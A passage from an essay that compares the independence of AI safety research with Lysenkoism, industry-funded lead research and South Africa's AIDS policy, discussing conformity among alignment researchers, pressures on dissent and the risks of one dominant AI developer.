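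The history of leaded petrol suggests that an immature field is easier for an industry to control. The study of low doses of lead was immature in 1926, as AI safety science is now. When a field has few settled results, a patron can fund the questions it likes, and honest researchers may come to believe the answers without anyone having to make them deny what they know. The lack of settled results therefore makes Robert Kehoe's industry-funded lead research a closer precedent than Lysenkoism, but it does not make the danger smaller.

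A second difference is that nobody is executing AI researchers for their views. Even the Weekly Sift's *Lysenkoism Comes to America* (2025), which compares the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., with Lysenko, notes that opponents risk losing government jobs and research grants but do not go to labour camps. The threat of dismissal should also silence fewer people in a country where dismissal has not recently been followed by arrest.

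Milder pressure still affects people who cannot easily ignore it. In a comment on academic freedom in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo said that he would remain as vocal as before but that pursuing the truth had become "fraught for younger (and less independently wealthy) researchers". Rewards can influence people too. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay estimated that he could earn about ten times his income by taking a job making AI more capable.

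Marks said that he publishes less of his work than he used to. Some of it is too dull to publish, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some would make models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who worry about helping competitors. Outsiders therefore see less of his research, though he is not being punished for an unwelcome conclusion.

South Africa's response to AIDS is better evidence that an official view can do great harm even when scientists who disagree are not imprisoned. Grimes (2025), in *"Make America Healthy Again" will make the world sicker*, describes how Thabo Mbeki's government embraced the views of a few people who denied that HIV causes AIDS. The government called antiretroviral drugs a plot by drug companies and denied them to patients. It dismissed a declaration, signed by more than 5,000 scientists and doctors, that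 HIV was the cause. By one estimate, more than 330,000 people died as a result of the government's policy.

South African scientists were free to dispute the government's view of AIDS, and research continued normally in the rest of the world. The government still did harm because it controlled the supply of drugs. Courts and protesters eventually forced it to change course. Similarly, free research on AI safety would not protect people if a developer could release a dangerous model whatever the researchers found.

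### Foreign researchers and a project without rivals

Soviet geneticists also had allies abroad. Borinskaya and colleagues note that geneticists from various countries met in Stockholm from 7 to 14 July 1948, less than three weeks before the Moscow session that condemned genetics. Foreign geneticists kept the field going and eventually helped to discredit Lysenko, but they could not reopen any Soviet laboratories.

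Foreign AI researchers are in a stronger position in one way: several countries and companies have capable models of their own. As long as that is true, the premise that no independent research remains is false. This may well last, and 80,000 Hours lists several reasons why power might stay distributed: AI may not become capable enough to change much, automated research may not give one developer a lasting lead, and people who hold power today will fight to keep it.

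Foreign researchers also have more at stake than they did in 1948. A failed Soviet harvest hurt mainly the Soviet Union, but a dangerous AI could harm people in other countries, even those that have excellent safety research but no access to the model.

Losing those rivals might improve safety, because a sole developer would have no competitor to race against and could spend longer on it. 80,000 Hours takes this argument seriously and thinks it unclear whether concentrated power would make other AI risks better or worse overall. However, the struggle to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless.

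Extra time also helps only if leaders act on what their researchers find. Suppose a developer with rivals has a 60% chance of finding a serious fault before release, and a sole developer has a 90% chance. If leaders fix 90% of known faults when a rival might expose them, but only 50% when nobody can, the developer with rivals fixes the fault 54% of the time and the sole developer 45%. The sole developer does better only if its leaders fix more than 60% of known faults. Lysenko had 16 years without official competition and did not use them to check his results.

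### A state that insists AI is dangerous

A government could also impose the opposite error. Fear of AI would give it a reason to take over companies, ban foreign models or restrict what people may say. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. Ngo argues that companies have already used the language of safety to control political speech. He cites an early Anthropic paper on harmful answers and counts three of its six kinds of harm as clearly ideological. Other readers might well think a company has good reasons not to sell a chatbot that produces extremist texts.

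Forcing researchers to report danger would damage the evidence just as forcing them to report safety does. With the test described earlier, if researchers who found nothing reported an alarm 90% of the time, each alarm would be only 1.08 times as probable from an unsafe model as from a safe one. Ten alarms would only about double the odds of danger. A single reassuring result reported despite the pressure would deserve much more attention.

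A false alarm could be harder to correct than a false reassurance. If a government bans an AI system that is actually safe, nobody sees it work safely, so the mistake may never become apparent. However, a later government can lift a ban, while it may be unable to undo the harm from an AI disaster.

In 2026 this worry seems more relevant to China than to the United States, given what their leaders have said about losing control of AI, but either government could change its position. The same protections would help against both errors, because a researcher who can safely publish alarming results can usually publish reassuring ones too.

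### Conformity without a ruler

Ngo's essay describes a field that conformed even though nobody ordered it to. He argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic repeatedly justified making AI more capable as a way of making it safer. For example, in 2021 a colleague at OpenAI told him that WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, was an alignment project. The colleague's reason was that a model that can look things up might be more honest. According to Ngo, WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

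Ngo says hardly anyone challenged such arguments openly, which he attributes partly to "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people". He himself once voted down a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He objects that people did the opposite of what they said they were trying to do and that their colleagues let them, though he does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

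*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to an earlier essay in the same series, lists a related mistake: the community gave up clear thinking about politics for the sake of conformity.

A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who joined in 2018, gave a more concrete example in the discussion. Staff guided researchers to answer questions about the risk that AI could destroy humanity by dismissing it as science-fiction alarmism and talking about health or climate instead. Relaxing this policy took months of internal argument, and the resistance came from the middle of the organisation rather than the top. On this account, DeepMind had something close to an official line on AI risk that its leaders had not asked for.

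Others disputed Ngo's conclusions. Marks agreed that he would have made many of the same choices as the researchers Ngo criticises, and said he should change course if those choices had made things worse, but he thought Ngo had not shown that they had. Safety research may have helped to produce models that mostly do not cause havoc and whose written reasoning developers can monitor.

Jan Kulveit, who works with an alignment research group in Prague, thought the incentives were the problem. In 2023 his group held back ideas that would have made AI more capable. It got almost no credit, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He would rather change the incentives than ask people to keep making sacrifices. Ngo replied that he was mainly trying to improve a few leaders and small groups, whose influence could grow quickly.

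These are recollections by people with strong views, and they disagree about whether working at an AI company helps or hurts a researcher's reputation. One participant said the community gives people from AI companies much more respect than researchers who stayed away. Another, Oliver Habryka, said that in his own circle, having worked on making AI more capable at such a company badly damaged a person's reputation. The discussion is also some evidence of openness, since a team leader at Anthropic answered a severe critic politely and at length. However, Ngo had money and had already left the industry, so his freedom to criticise it is weaker evidence that junior staff could do the same.

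Conformity of this kind may matter most because it prepares a field to accept an official doctrine. Vavilov was hesitating to criticise Lysenko's genetics in public 13 years before Stalin imposed it. A field whose members already avoid criticising powerful people would probably resist less if one of those people endorsed a false view. But without an endorsement, correction is much easier, because a critic faces embarrassment and lost income rather than a decree.

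### "Lysenkoism" as a political label

Salmon and Jussim (2022), in *Lysenkoism then and now*, call Lysenko's story a cautionary tale of "censorious social norms". But a dictator approved Lysenko's campaign and ministries enforced it, so applying his name to social pressure stretches the term well beyond its original meaning.

People outside the Soviet Union used the case in political arguments almost from the start. Roll-Hansen cites an exchange in an American magazine, the *Saturday Review of Literature*. Hermann Muller published "The Destruction of Science in the USSR" there in December 1948. The following April, the playwright George Bernard Shaw gave his own account of the controversy, and Muller replied in the same issue with "It Still Isn't a Science".

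*How Lysenkoism Became Pseudoscience*, by the historian Michael Gordin, examines how American scientists of the period turned Lysenko's disputed theory into a standard example of false science. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov treat the controversy as global, but fought in each country for local reasons. According to Iida (2015), geneticists in Japan were sympathetic at first and became sharply critical around 1950, as the political situation changed. So even people who were right about Lysenko did not always reach their position through evidence alone.

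These historians' work suggests two reasons for caution about the comparison. John Marks, in the second volume edited by deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, argues that using "Lysenkoism" as an insult makes it harder to study Lysenko's biology as science and to draw parallels with other cases. Siegelbaum adds that what happened in genetics was less typical of how science and ideology interact than people often recognise. Someone who knows only about Lysenko will therefore tend to expect any political interference in science to end the same way.

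Grimes's recent article, which attacks Kennedy's health policy under the heading "Echoes of Lysenkoism", shows how the label can distort history. Grimes writes that the authorities executed or imprisoned about 3,000 scientists, but most of them probably lost only their jobs. Grimes also writes that Lysenko's methods led to mass starvation across the Soviet Union, though the great Soviet famines had other main causes, and that a "coup by Soviet nuclear scientists" ended his power in 1964, though the party's Central Committee removed Khrushchev. These errors do not make Grimes wrong about vaccines, and Kennedy's removal of the members of an independent vaccine committee is serious regardless of the comparison.

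Five weeks earlier, HotAir's *The Technocrats Are Falling as Their Ideology Fails* (2025) had used the same history to argue against "technocrats" from the political right. It also blamed Lysenko for famines that killed millions.

People who think AI is dangerous could accuse a company that calls its models safe of Lysenkoism just as easily as people who think AI is safe could accuse researchers who raise alarms. Either accusation is weak without evidence that a patron endorsed a view and that people suffered for disputing it.

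### The conditions compared

The last column of the table describes a hypothetical future in which one company or government controls the only AI systems at the frontier.

| Condition | Soviet genetics, 1948 | AI safety science, late 2026 | AI safety science under one dominant actor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stake in one answer | Stalin had personally backed Lysenko | Developers profit from a reputation for safety but also fear a disaster | The same mixed motives, with more power at stake |
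| Jobs and money | The state employed nearly every biologist | Several companies, governments and philanthropists pay researchers | One actor pays for most of the work |
| Access to evidence | Plants and flies were easy to obtain, but the state controlled the laboratories | Each developer sets the terms for studying its best models | One actor decides who may study the models that matter most |
| Signs of failure | Harvests came every year but had many possible causes | Incidents expose some faults, and tests may miss others | Similar faults, with fewer outsiders able to detect or explain them |
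| Penalty for dissent | Dismissal, after years of arrests and executions | Some people have lost posts or left, but seldom clearly because of a finding about safety | Possible exclusion from the whole field |
| Independent research | Almost none in the open at home, but plenty abroad | Rival developers, universities and outside evaluators, often with limited access | Little at the frontier, and perhaps dependent on the dominant actor's own AI |
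| Official doctrine | Yes | None that AI is safe | Possible, but not inevitable |
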